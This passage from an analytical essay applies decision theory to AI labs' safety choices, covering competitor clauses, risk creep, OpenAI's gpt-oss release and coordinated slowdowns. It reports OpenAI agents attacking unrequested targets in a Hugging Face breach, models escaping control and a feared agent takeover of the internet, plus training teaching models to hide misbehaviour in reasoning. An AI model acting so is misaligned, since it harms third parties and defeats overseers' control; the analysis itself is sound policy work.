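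A reader replied that one developer's marginal risk could be much smaller than that. In his example, each of three developers has an independent 80 percent chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. The first to build one determines what happens, and has only a 10 percent chance of having aligned it well enough. The chance that at least one developer succeeds is 99.2 percent, so the risk of catastrophe is 0.992 × 0.9, or 89.3 percent. If one developer dropped out, the risk would be 0.96 × 0.9, or 86.4 percent. Each developer adds only 2.9 percentage points to the risk created by the other two.

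This is a good argument that a lone developer can't achieve much by leaving. But the three marginal risks add up to less than 9 points, while the risk would fall by 89 points if all three developers left. More than 80 points of risk would therefore appear in nobody's assessment, even if every developer measured its own marginal risk perfectly.

Courts have faced a similar problem. In their brief, Williams and colleagues imagine someone who worked in five asbestos mines, any two of which would have exposed him to enough asbestos to cause his cancer. Each company could say that he would have become ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every company liable. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies could face similar claims, especially if they had recognised a risk and then weakened their safeguards because a competitor had weakened its own.

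### What a lab would have to establish

OpenAI and Anthropic have defended their clauses by arguing that lowering safeguards would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues argue that to know this, a lab must establish that the rival's model has crossed the relevant capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would not meaningfully raise the total risk. If the lab is 90 percent confident of each claim, and its possible errors about them are independent, it should be only 73 percent confident that all three are true.

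Labs struggle to judge even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required ASL-3 safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. Under a competitor clause, however, a lab that overestimated a rival's model would end up with weaker safeguards. The lab may have to rely on the rival's announcements, which can exaggerate a model's performance or report results from tests that aren't comparable. Labs have sometimes evaluated one another's models, which could help.

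A rival's safeguards are even harder to assess. The rival may keep some of them secret so that attackers can't study them, and others may not visibly affect the model's behavior. Two labs can also use different methods to achieve the same protection. Since labs seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, they are unlikely to measure anyone else's reliably. They also have a commercial reason to underrate a competitor's precautions, because doing so would let them spend less on their own.

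Even a lab with complete information about its rival would have to work out what attackers and users would do. For deliberate misuse, the total risk stays constant only under several conditions:

| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Attackers know that the rival's model can help them | They may know only the more famous model, and try that first |
| They can easily switch to the rival's model | An open model may be harder to set up than one they already use |
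| Using both models gives them no extra help | Each model may be good at a different part of the attack |

Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely to hold and the other two questionable.

Accidents are different because the people harmed aren't looking for the most dangerous model. Suppose a poorly protected chatbot gives one user in a million fatally bad health advice. If a second lab with 50 million users of its own lowers its safeguards to match, about 50 more people will die, however many the first chatbot has harmed.

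The argument is weakest for loss of control. If each model independently has a 1 percent chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent with two models and 9.6 percent with ten. Escaped models might also exchange code or reinforce one another's harmful behaviour, in which case the danger would grow faster than the number of models.

### Ten acceptable releases

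Suppose the total risk of catastrophe starts at 2 percent, and every lab considers a release acceptable if it adds no more than one percentage point to the existing risk. Ten labs release models one after another, and each adds exactly one point.

| Release | Total before | Total after | Increase over the latest total | Increase over the original 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2% | 3% | 1 point | 1 point |
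| 2nd | 3% | 4% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 5th | 6% | 7% | 1 point | 5 points |
| 10th | 11% | 12% | 1 point | 10 points |

Every release passes, but the total risk reaches 12 percent, six times the original. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, calls this gradual growth "risk creep". Williams and colleagues compare it to the frog that doesn't notice its water slowly getting hotter.

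Each lab is right to treat earlier releases as fixed. When the fifth lab makes its assessment, the first four models are already available, so they are as fixed as the condition of Savage's egg. But it also assumes that later labs' safeguards don't depend on its own act. This assumption of act-state independence is false, because the fifth lab's release becomes part of the baseline that the sixth lab will use.

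A lab can correct for this by estimating how likely its release is to lead to others. Suppose each release that adds a point creates an 80 percent chance that the next lab will use the higher baseline to justify adding a point too, and that the next lab would otherwise add no risk. The first of the ten labs should then expect its release to add 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, up to the tenth release, or about 4.5 points in total.

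| Chance that each release leads to the next | Expected increase caused by the first release |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 point |
| 50% | 2 points |
| 80% | 4.5 points |
| 100% | 10 points |

If the lab thinks its model's benefits justify up to three points of added risk, it should release the model only if the chance that other labs weaken their safeguards is below about 67 percent. Under the causal rule, this chance should exclude labs that would have weakened their safeguards anyway, for example because their customers complain about refusals.

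Standards can also fall suddenly. If one lab drops its safeguards, several others may use their competitor clauses at once to avoid losing business. OpenAI promised to remain more protective than the other developer to prevent such a race to the bottom, but the promise only requires a lab to be more protective than the least careful developer. If six labs have safeguards that score 90 out of 100 and a seventh has safeguards that score 20, all six could fall to 21 and still keep the promise. Only OpenAI's other main condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, would prevent this, and labs find that very difficult to judge.

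Other industries use marginal risk differently. Under one principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so each improvement raises the standard for later systems. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an airline relax its precautions because a competitor had killed more passengers. They acknowledge that biologists sometimes reason more like the AI labs, and consider it less risky to study a virus that several laboratories already hold than a new one. But those biologists work under strict regulation.

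### Keeping the baseline fixed

A lab could instead measure every release against the original 2 percent, so that the risks earlier labs had accepted would no longer raise the baseline. With the same allowance of one point, the first release would pass and the second would fail, because the total would then be two points above the baseline.

However, a pre-AI baseline doesn't prevent risk creep unless someone also keeps track of the total risk. If each release is a more capable model that replaces the last, the tenth model is ten points more dangerous than the tools of 2023, and a direct comparison will show that. But if the ten models are equally dangerous and each adds a point of its own, a lab that compares only its own model with the tools of 2023 will find an increase of one point. To find the full increase, it has to add up the risk from all ten.

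A fixed baseline puts a lab at a disadvantage if its rivals ignore it. Suppose nine rivals have already raised the total risk to 11 percent, and a careful lab has a model that would add only 0.1 points. Under a limit of 3 percent, the lab couldn't release the model even if it added no risk. If its customers used a rival's model instead, in ways that added 0.3 points, the total would be higher than if the lab had broken its own rule and released its model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that labs may be unable to sustain fixed standards unless the whole industry adopts them. It also points out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, which a baseline from 2023 can't reflect.

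The forum suggests that labs could promise to be at least as strict as the current industry standard, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. This would stop a lab from using one careless competitor as an excuse for weaker safeguards. But if most labs weakened their safeguards, the promise would require less of them.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that labs state which kind of baseline they are using, disclose more about what contributes to the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. It does not ask them to give up post-AI baselines. Anthropic already does some of this. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one aim of its Risk Reports is to be candid about models that pose a high absolute risk even when they add little marginal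 risk. Such a report would show that the total risk had reached 12 percent, but each lab could still decide that its own next percentage point was acceptable.

Labs could also divide the allowance in advance. If they agreed that ten releases could together add one percentage point of risk, each could add 0.1 points, and the total would stop at 3 percent. The careful lab could then release its model even if its rivals had broken the agreement, because its own contribution would be within its share. But the labs would need to measure risk to a tenth of a percentage point and agree on how many releases to allow. The total would also still rise above 3 percent if some labs cheated.

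## Releasing model weights openly: OpenAI's gpt-oss

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open language models in about five years. It defended the release partly on the grounds of marginal risk, comparing the larger model with models that other labs had already published. A mistake in such a comparison matters more when a lab releases weights than when it weakens most safeguards, because it can restore a safeguard but can't take back weights that people have downloaded.

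OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that openly released models carry different risks from models that run only on OpenAI's servers. When a model runs only on its servers, OpenAI can add protections later or cut off a user. It can't do either for a copy on someone else's computer, and determined attackers can train that copy further for harmful purposes.

### The worst-case evaluation

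Developers of earlier open models often estimated a model's danger by measuring how often it refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version, not what an attacker could turn it into. To find the upper limit of the risk, they trained private copies of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

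For both subjects, they compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold. For biology, they also compared them with the results of three open models from Chinese labs (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and, where they could, with the scores of human experts.

In biology, the specially trained copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. It answered written questions well but was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was generally the strongest of the open models, usually by a small margin. On most tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available.

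In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. None of the models could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. They mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

The comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to rival open models, because OpenAI gave it extra training but did not give them any, and their worst-case versions might have scored higher too. Other limitations could have made gpt-oss look safer. The training data were fairly small, the tools were simple, and most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

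### How the findings supported release

OpenAI says in its framework that it will not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Reducing them enough would be very difficult for an open-weight model, since many of the usual safeguards work only on the company's own servers. The finding that even the worst-case copies stayed below High therefore removed the main obstacle to release. The comparison with other open models added a second argument, that attackers would gain little from gpt-oss that they couldn't already get elsewhere.

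The second argument depended on when OpenAI made the comparison. The company first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested the models, found that the specially trained copy of gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the testing. OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had finished testing before those two releases, the same model would have looked like a bigger step.

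Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI's approach relied on "a moving target" and had no external oversight. They note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks, without publishing comparable evaluations. By then, developers could also judge the next release against gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues warn that this risk creep could raise open models to the High or Critical level, so they want developers to consider absolute risk as well. The High threshold helps because competitors' releases don't change it. A model above the threshold would fail the first of OpenAI's two tests even if many similar models were already available, though one just below it could still pass both.

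### If someone else would release anyway

Suppose a set of weights would cause 10 units of harm if it or an equivalent set became available, and none otherwise. The figures in this example are invented.

| Act | Someone else releases an equivalent | Nobody else does |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | 10 |
| Withhold | 10 | 0 |

If there is a 70 percent chance that someone else releases an equivalent, withholding the weights leads to an expected harm of 7 units and releasing them leads to 10, so the release adds 3. A critic who blames the lab for all 10 ignores the harm that a rival's release might have caused anyway. Defenders make a different mistake when they say that the weights would be available anyway, because they treat a 70 percent chance as a certainty.

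The 70 percent has to be the chance that others release *if the lab withholds*. If they release after the lab does, the harm in this table doesn't change, because the weights would already be available. If the chance is *r*, the lab's release adds 10 × (1 − *r*) units of harm.

| Chance that others release if the lab withholds | Expected harm if the lab withholds | Harm added by releasing |
|---|---|---|
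| 40% | 4 | 6 |
| 70% | 7 | 3 |
| 85% | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 0, apart from bringing it forward |

A lab might observe that rivals usually release their weights and estimate a 70 percent chance that one will do so even if the lab doesn't. But if rivals release partly to keep up with the lab, its restraint might lower that chance to 40 percent. The chance that no rival releases would then be 60 percent rather than 30, so releasing would add twice as much harm as the lab had thought. Restraint might instead raise the chance of a rival release to 85 percent if a rival saw an opportunity to win the customers who wanted open weights.

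As with pauses, labs may act alike only because they see similar test results. Suppose that, for this reason alone, others release 80 percent of the time when the lab releases and 40 percent of the time when it withholds. Releasing then adds 6 units under the evidential rule. Under the causal rule, it adds only 4 if the lab is equally likely to release or withhold.

The timing of a release can matter even if others are certain to release. Suppose the weights would cause half a unit of harm each month until new defences are ready 20 months from now, and a rival would release an equivalent in three months. Releasing today would then cause 10 units of harm, compared with 8.5 if the lab waited for the rival to release. But if defenders start work only once the weights are out, the total harm is the same and releasing today only makes it start three months earlier.

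If OpenAI had not released gpt-oss, other developers would probably have released similar models soon anyway. Comparable open models existed before the release, and more followed within weeks. A few weeks is little time to develop a model, so DeepSeek and Alibaba had probably done most of the work before August 5. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little harm, although it doesn't show what either company would have done if OpenAI had consistently refused to publish weights.

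### Benefits on the same footing

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes the main benefits of open weights. Scientists can do research that requires direct access to a model. Companies can adapt models to their own needs and keep private data on their own machines, and more people get a say in how models should behave. Open weights may also increase competition among businesses that build on AI models, though Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights would do much to reduce concentration in the markets for chips and computing power.

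Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help protect itself during the breach by OpenAI's model, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

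A lab should discount these benefits the same way it discounts the harms. If researchers could soon use a rival's weights for the same experiments, the lab can't credit its release with all the discoveries while leaving out the harm that would have happened anyway.

Suppose available weights bring 6 units of shared benefits along with the 10 units of harm, no matter who releases them. The lab's release would also bring 2 units of benefits that no rival's release could provide.

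| Chance that others release if the lab withholds | Harm added | Shared benefits added | Benefits only this lab can provide | Net effect of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| 40% | 6 | 3.6 | 2 | −0.4 |
| 70% | 3 | 1.8 | 2 | +0.8 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |

The break-even probability is 50 percent. A lab that put the probability at 70 percent would release the weights, but if withholding them would lower it to 40 percent, the lab should withhold them.

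Without the last 2 units, releasing would do more harm than good at every probability below 100 percent and make no difference at 100 percent. The likelihood that someone else will do it anyway reduces the harm that a release adds, but can't make the release beneficial. Anyone who defends a release on these grounds therefore also needs to identify a benefit that depends on this particular lab.

OpenAI could name at least one benefit of releasing gpt-oss. It hoped that outside researchers would use the models to study how to monitor chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI chose not to train gpt-oss to make this reasoning look acceptable, because it had found that such training can teach models to hide misbehaviour. An American lab can also offer businesses an alternative to Chinese models. That benefit may grow when Chinese labs release more, since businesses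 would otherwise have little else to choose from.

### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

A lab can't take back model weights once it has released them. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write that open models have "no undo button". Waiting therefore has value if the lab might learn something that would change its decision, because it can still release the weights later.

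Suppose no rival can release an equivalent, and releasing brings 11 units of benefits. The harm is equally likely to be 2 units or 18, so it averages 10, and releasing now is worth 1 unit on average. Suppose also that six months of tests would reveal the true harm, but the delay would reduce the benefits by 1 unit. If the harm were 2, the lab would release and gain 11 − 1 − 2 = 8 units. If it were 18, the lab would withhold the weights and gain nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 4 units on average, 3 more than releasing now.

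The lab gains those 3 units because it can avoid the bad case. If it instead offered the model only through its own servers, it could start at once and withdraw the model if the tests went badly, so it would have less reason to wait.

Waiting is worth less if a rival might release an equivalent model first. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that one does so during the six months, and that its release would have the same average value as the lab releasing now, 1 unit. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 units, only 0.9 more than releasing now. The lab's restraint may lower the chance of a rival release. If it fell to 40 percent, waiting would be worth 2.8 units.

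Labs do sometimes delay releasing weights. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. In October 2026, the French company Mistral offered its new model, Large 4, through its own service for about three weeks before releasing the weights. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral planned to use that time for testing with developers, security experts and governments. If a serious problem had appeared, Mistral could still have kept the weights private.

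But Mistral also kept training the model. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, rose from 28 to 41 percent during the preview. Some early testers may have examined a weaker model than the one Mistral released. Waiting is most informative if the lab tests the version it plans to publish.

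### Tiered release or openness by default

Özcan and colleagues wrote *Beyond the Binary* in July 2025 and posted it as a preprint in February 2026. They propose a tiered system in which developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. More capable models would face stricter conditions, and some weights might eventually be available only to verified users for approved purposes. They argue that without testing before release, people may discover that a model is dangerous only after someone has misused it.

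They acknowledge that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. If only one lab adopted the tiers, it would give up benefits while attackers used its rivals' weights. If the same tiers applied to everyone, rivals would be less likely to release an equivalent, and each lab's restraint would prevent more harm. The proposal therefore depends on wide adoption, which still seems distant. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and that a voluntary White House scheme for reviewing models' cyber risks didn't yet cover open models.

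AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when there is convincing evidence of a risk that governments can't reduce by less burdensome means. Otherwise, it argues, everyone would have to rent capable AI from a few companies, without being able to inspect or control it. The essay still accepts that developers might have to obtain outside evaluations before a release and share the results with governments.

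The two sides disagree partly about what irreversibility implies. A lab can't recall its weights, but society can still reduce the harm they do. The AI Frontiers essay points out that security companies can fix software flaws and that suppliers can control the materials needed for weapons. Such defences reduce the harm from a mistaken release, and therefore the benefit of waiting. Waiting can also do lasting harm if businesses come to depend on a few closed providers and find it hard to leave.

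The history of the debate gives each side some support. In October 2023, researchers from MIT studied what a malicious user could learn from an open model about creating dangerous pathogens, and recommended against letting the weights of such models spread. Kapoor and colleagues object that the study made no comparison with information already on the internet. Follow-up studies by RAND and OpenAI made that comparison, and neither found that people with a language model were significantly better at finding the relevant information. These results were a good reason to doubt the original conclusion, but they applied to the models of the time.

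In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws but already added considerable risk from non-consensual deepfakes. They cautioned that their finding of low marginal risk didn't rule out a higher one later.

In cybersecurity, the later evidence is more worrying. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American AI developer found in September 2026 that the newest open model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, could build complete cyberattacks on its own. The developer judged it comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model that its maker had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A lab that relied on the 2024 assessment today would badly underestimate what open models can do.

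### The open models of late 2026

The committee published those findings on November 20, 2026, in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China. The committees' Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, investigated why American companies use Chinese open models and found that the models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best closed ones. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, and DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

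The chairs compare this with the spread of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairs want the United States to develop its own open models, which would reduce companies' dependence on China. Only some labs can provide this benefit, and it could justify an American release even if equivalent Chinese weights were already available. But the release would not reduce misuse of Chinese models, because attackers would still have the weights they had downloaded.

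Within two weeks, on December 1, Amazon released the weights of a new American model, Ergo, built for software engineering and other long tasks. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo scored 65 percent on a private set of software tasks, higher than any other open model Amazon tested. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open model, scored 59 percent, and the closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85 percent. But Kimi was ahead of Ergo on eight of the nine public tests that Amazon lists.

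Something close to Ergo was already available for ordinary work. Amazon's release probably added more choice than capability, including the option of a faster and slightly cheaper model from an American company. Coding scores aren't enough to establish that the release added just as little risk. That would require tests of dangerous abilities, like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

Even on ordinary tasks, it isn't always clear whether two models are equally capable. In the Terminal-Bench results Mistral published, Large 4 scored one point higher than GLM-5.3, another of Z.ai's open models. In Amazon's own runs, Large 4 scored almost seven points lower than GLM-5.3. A lab that wanted to claim its model was no more capable than existing ones could choose whichever comparison supported that claim.

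### Whether releases respond to one another

American and European companies appear to be responding to Chinese releases. According to the AI Frontiers essay, models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 revived American interest in open weights. The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*, presents that model as a competitor to the Chinese ones. Mistral itself emphasises "sovereign AI", which lets organisations run and control a model themselves, and Amazon says its customers asked for more control.

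Releases that come close together are weaker evidence. The American company Reflection AI announced its open model Beam the day before Mistral's preview. But Franzen reports that Mistral had spent about two months training Large 4, so it can't have built the model in response to Beam. Companies that face the same customers and Chinese competition may release models at similar times even if none would change its plans in response to another.

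It is harder to tell whether Chinese labs would release less if American labs withheld their weights. The House chairs describe open release as a Chinese strategy, backed by state money, to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. If they are right, an American lab that withheld its weights would do little to discourage Chinese releases, and might encourage them by leaving more of the market open. In the harm table, *r* would then be closer to 85 percent than to 40.

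American labs may still influence what their Chinese rivals can release. The chairs say that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from closed American models and so copy the models' abilities. A lab that keeps its weights private but sells access to the model may therefore contribute to the next Chinese open release. If so, withholding weights prevents less harm than it seems to, unless the lab also stops this copying.

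A release can also affect later models. Suppose that releasing weights makes a rival 20 percentage points more likely to release a stronger open model, which would cause another 5 units of harm. That adds 1 unit to the expected harm of the first release, raising it from 3 units to 4. The stronger model would also bring benefits, which the lab should count in the same way.

Chinese labs may not keep releasing their models openly, whatever American labs do. The House chairs report that some new licences for Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Beijing does restrict access, an American lab will have less reason to assume that an equivalent model would be available anyway, and its own releases would add more to both the harms and the shared benefits.

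## Several labs deciding at once whether to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down together. By that evening, the heads of SpaceX and OpenAI and the chair of Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea. When several labs face the same choice at once, each lab has to treat the others' acts as uncertain states and ask how its own decision is connected to them.

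### The September proposal

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, which he thinks has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He also points to the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. His remedy is pacing, which means slowing capability progress so that safety work can keep up, without stopping it. He proposes three steps:

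- **Embedded evaluators:** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders continuing access, like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- **Democratic coordination:** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
- **Global coordination:** Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

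Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately. The limits on speed come in later steps, which need other companies or governments to agree.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes the responses on the day the essay appeared. An hour after it was published, Elon Musk of SpaceX quoted it and wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. That night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

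In April, Grace had asked in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026) why these same four men, who all say AI poses a huge risk, couldn't simply agree to stop. Huamani and Chan, in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), list competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. The statement cites intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone.

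### How one lab's choice is connected to another's

If a lab slows down, its rivals may be more likely to slow down too, for any of three reasons.

One lab's restraint may influence its rivals, either by persuading them or by making it easier for them to follow. Musk's statement is the most likely example of this from September, because it came an hour after Amodei's essay and responded to it directly.

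Another possible explanation is a common cause, such as an incident that alarms every lab. This fits OpenAI better. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and later that the industry might have to pace development. That was more than six weeks before Amodei's essay. Six days before the essay, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" (Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). The essay may have affected when Altman declared his support, but he was already moving toward it. Huamani and Chan also trace the September consensus to an Anthropic researcher's resignation and his warning about the dangers, which everyone in the industry could read.

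The labs may also reason alike. Managers with similar information and habits of thought will often reach the same conclusion without talking to each other. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so some similarity between those two labs would not be surprising. A lab that decides to slow down could then take its decision as a sign that its rivals are deciding the same.

All this concerns what the labs' leaders said. A lab gives up much less by endorsing a slowdown than by slowing down, and Berkowitz notes that the leaders had yet to agree on what "slow" means.

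### When racing dominates

Suppose two labs must each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives invented value scores for one of them, and the other lab's table is the same.

| Act | Other lab slows | Other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 80 | 40 |
| Race | 90 | 50 |

A lab gets 10 more by racing than by slowing down, whatever the other lab does, so racing is the dominant strategy. But each lab gets 50 if both race and 80 if both slow down, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

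Now suppose the two labs' choices match with probability *r*, whether a lab slows or races. Under the evidential rule, slowing scores 80*r* + 40(1 − *r*) = 40 + 40*r*, and racing scores 50*r* + 90(1 − *r*) = 90 − 40*r*. Slowing is better when *r* is above 0.625. At 0.8, for example, slowing scores 72 and racing scores 58.

Under the causal rule, the answer depends on why the choices match. If they are merely correlated, the lab should race at every value of *r*, because its choice doesn't change what the other lab does. If they match entirely because the lab's choice influences the other lab's, the causal scores are the same as the evidential ones.

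The link between the two labs' choices may come partly from influence and partly from shared evidence. If *r* is 0.7, the other lab has a 70 percent chance of slowing if this one slows and a 30 percent chance if it races, a difference of 40 percentage points. Slowing loses this lab 10 units, and each point by which it raises the other lab's chance of slowing is worth 0.4 units, so it must raise that chance by 25 points to make up the loss. If influence accounts for only 15 of the 40 points and shared evidence for the rest, the evidential rule counts all 40 and favours slowing by 6 units, while the causal rule counts only the 15 and favours racing by 4.

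### Whether companies should count the correlation

David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between similar people is a Newcomb problem, because each person's choice serves as a prediction of the other's. The general dispute between the two rules therefore applies to the labs, though there are also arguments about companies in particular.

One argument for counting the correlation between labs' choices is that a lab will predict its rivals' choices badly if it treats them as unconnected with its own. When the choices match 80 percent of the time, labs that slow down do better on average than labs that race. The correlation is also harder to discount when it comes from similar reasoning than when it comes from a common cause such as shared evidence, because a lab can examine the evidence before it decides but can't know the result of its own deliberation until it has finished.

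However, a common cause that everyone can see gives a lab no reason to slow in the dominance game, even under the evidential rule. Suppose the evidence about AI turns out to be alarming half the time, and each lab independently slows with probability 0.9 if it is alarming and 0.1 if it isn't. Their choices then match 82 percent of the time, so a lab that hadn't seen the evidence would score slowing at 72.8 and racing at 57.2. A lab that has seen alarming evidence gives its rival a 90 percent chance of slowing whatever it does itself, so it scores slowing at 76 and racing at 86. By September every lab knew about the Hugging Face breach, so no lab could learn anything more about that shared alarm from its own decision. Similarly, a lab's private test results may suggest that rivals have seen something similar, but the lab learns this from the results and not from its own response to them.

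The argument from similar reasoning is also weaker for companies than for identical twins. A lab in the lead faces different choices from one that is catching up, and investors, boards and governments put different pressures on each. OpenAI postponed its public offering, saying it had too much safety work to do, while Anthropic went ahead with its own. Few labs have had to make this decision, so there is no track record for estimating *r*.

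If a lab slows only because it thinks its rivals reason as it does, its choice is evidence only about rivals that accept that argument. Suppose the other lab either accepts the argument and makes the same choice, or races. Under the evidential rule, slowing is then better only if the probability of the first case is above 25 percent. A lab that knows its rival's managers may have an opinion about that probability, but both companies' alarm in September doesn't establish whether it is above 25 percent.

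### When the disaster is shared

A lab that races against a slower rival scores 90 only if it can benefit from its lead. If racing might cause a disaster that would hurt both labs, the lead is worth less. Suppose this lowers the score to 70.

| Act | Other lab slows | Other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 80 | 40 |
| Race | 70 | 50 |

Neither slowing nor racing dominates now, because this lab does best by matching the other lab's choice. If the other lab slows with probability *p* regardless of what this lab does, slowing scores 40 + 40*p* and racing scores 50 + 20*p*, so slowing is better when *p* is above one half.

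The two decision rules disagree less in this game. If the labs' choices match with probability *r*, the evidential rule favours slowing whenever *r* is above one half, so any tendency to match is enough. The causal rule also favours slowing if the lab has other grounds for thinking its rival will probably slow, which public evidence can supply. With the probabilities from the last example, a lab that has seen alarming evidence scores slowing at 76 and racing at 68. Evidence that acts as a common cause of both labs' choices is therefore a good reason to slow in this game, although it was not one in the dominance game.

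A lab might try to provide such grounds by announcing that it will slow down. If its rivals believe it, they should slow down too. But a lab that intended to race would make the same announcement, since it would get 70 instead of 50 if its rivals slowed down. Sacks suspected something like this, and wrote that if the companies didn't slow down voluntarily, their statements had been a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick.

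### Ratifiability

Jeffrey concluded from Newcomb's problem that the evidential score isn't always the right guide, and he added a further test, ratifiability, to the second edition of his book. An act is ratifiable if it would still be best once the person knew she was going to choose it. Skyrms defines this by supposing that the person will do the act, working out how likely each state then is, and scoring all the acts with those probabilities. The act is ratifiable if no alternative scores higher.

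The next table applies this to both games, with choices that match 80 percent of the time.

| Game | What the lab learns | Score of slowing | Score of racing | Is that act ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing dominates | It will slow | 72 | 82 | No |
| Racing dominates | It will race | 48 | 58 | Yes |
| Shared disaster | It will slow | 72 | 66 | Yes |
| Shared disaster | It will race | 48 | 54 | Yes |

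In the shared-disaster game, a lab that learns it is going to slow also learns that its rival probably will, which makes slowing the better choice. If it learns that it is going to race, it should expect its rival to race too, and racing becomes better. Both options are ratifiable because the labs' choices tend to match. If the labs' choices were independent and the rival had a 60 percent chance of slowing, slowing would score 64 and racing 62 whatever the lab learned about its own choice, so only slowing would be ratifiable.

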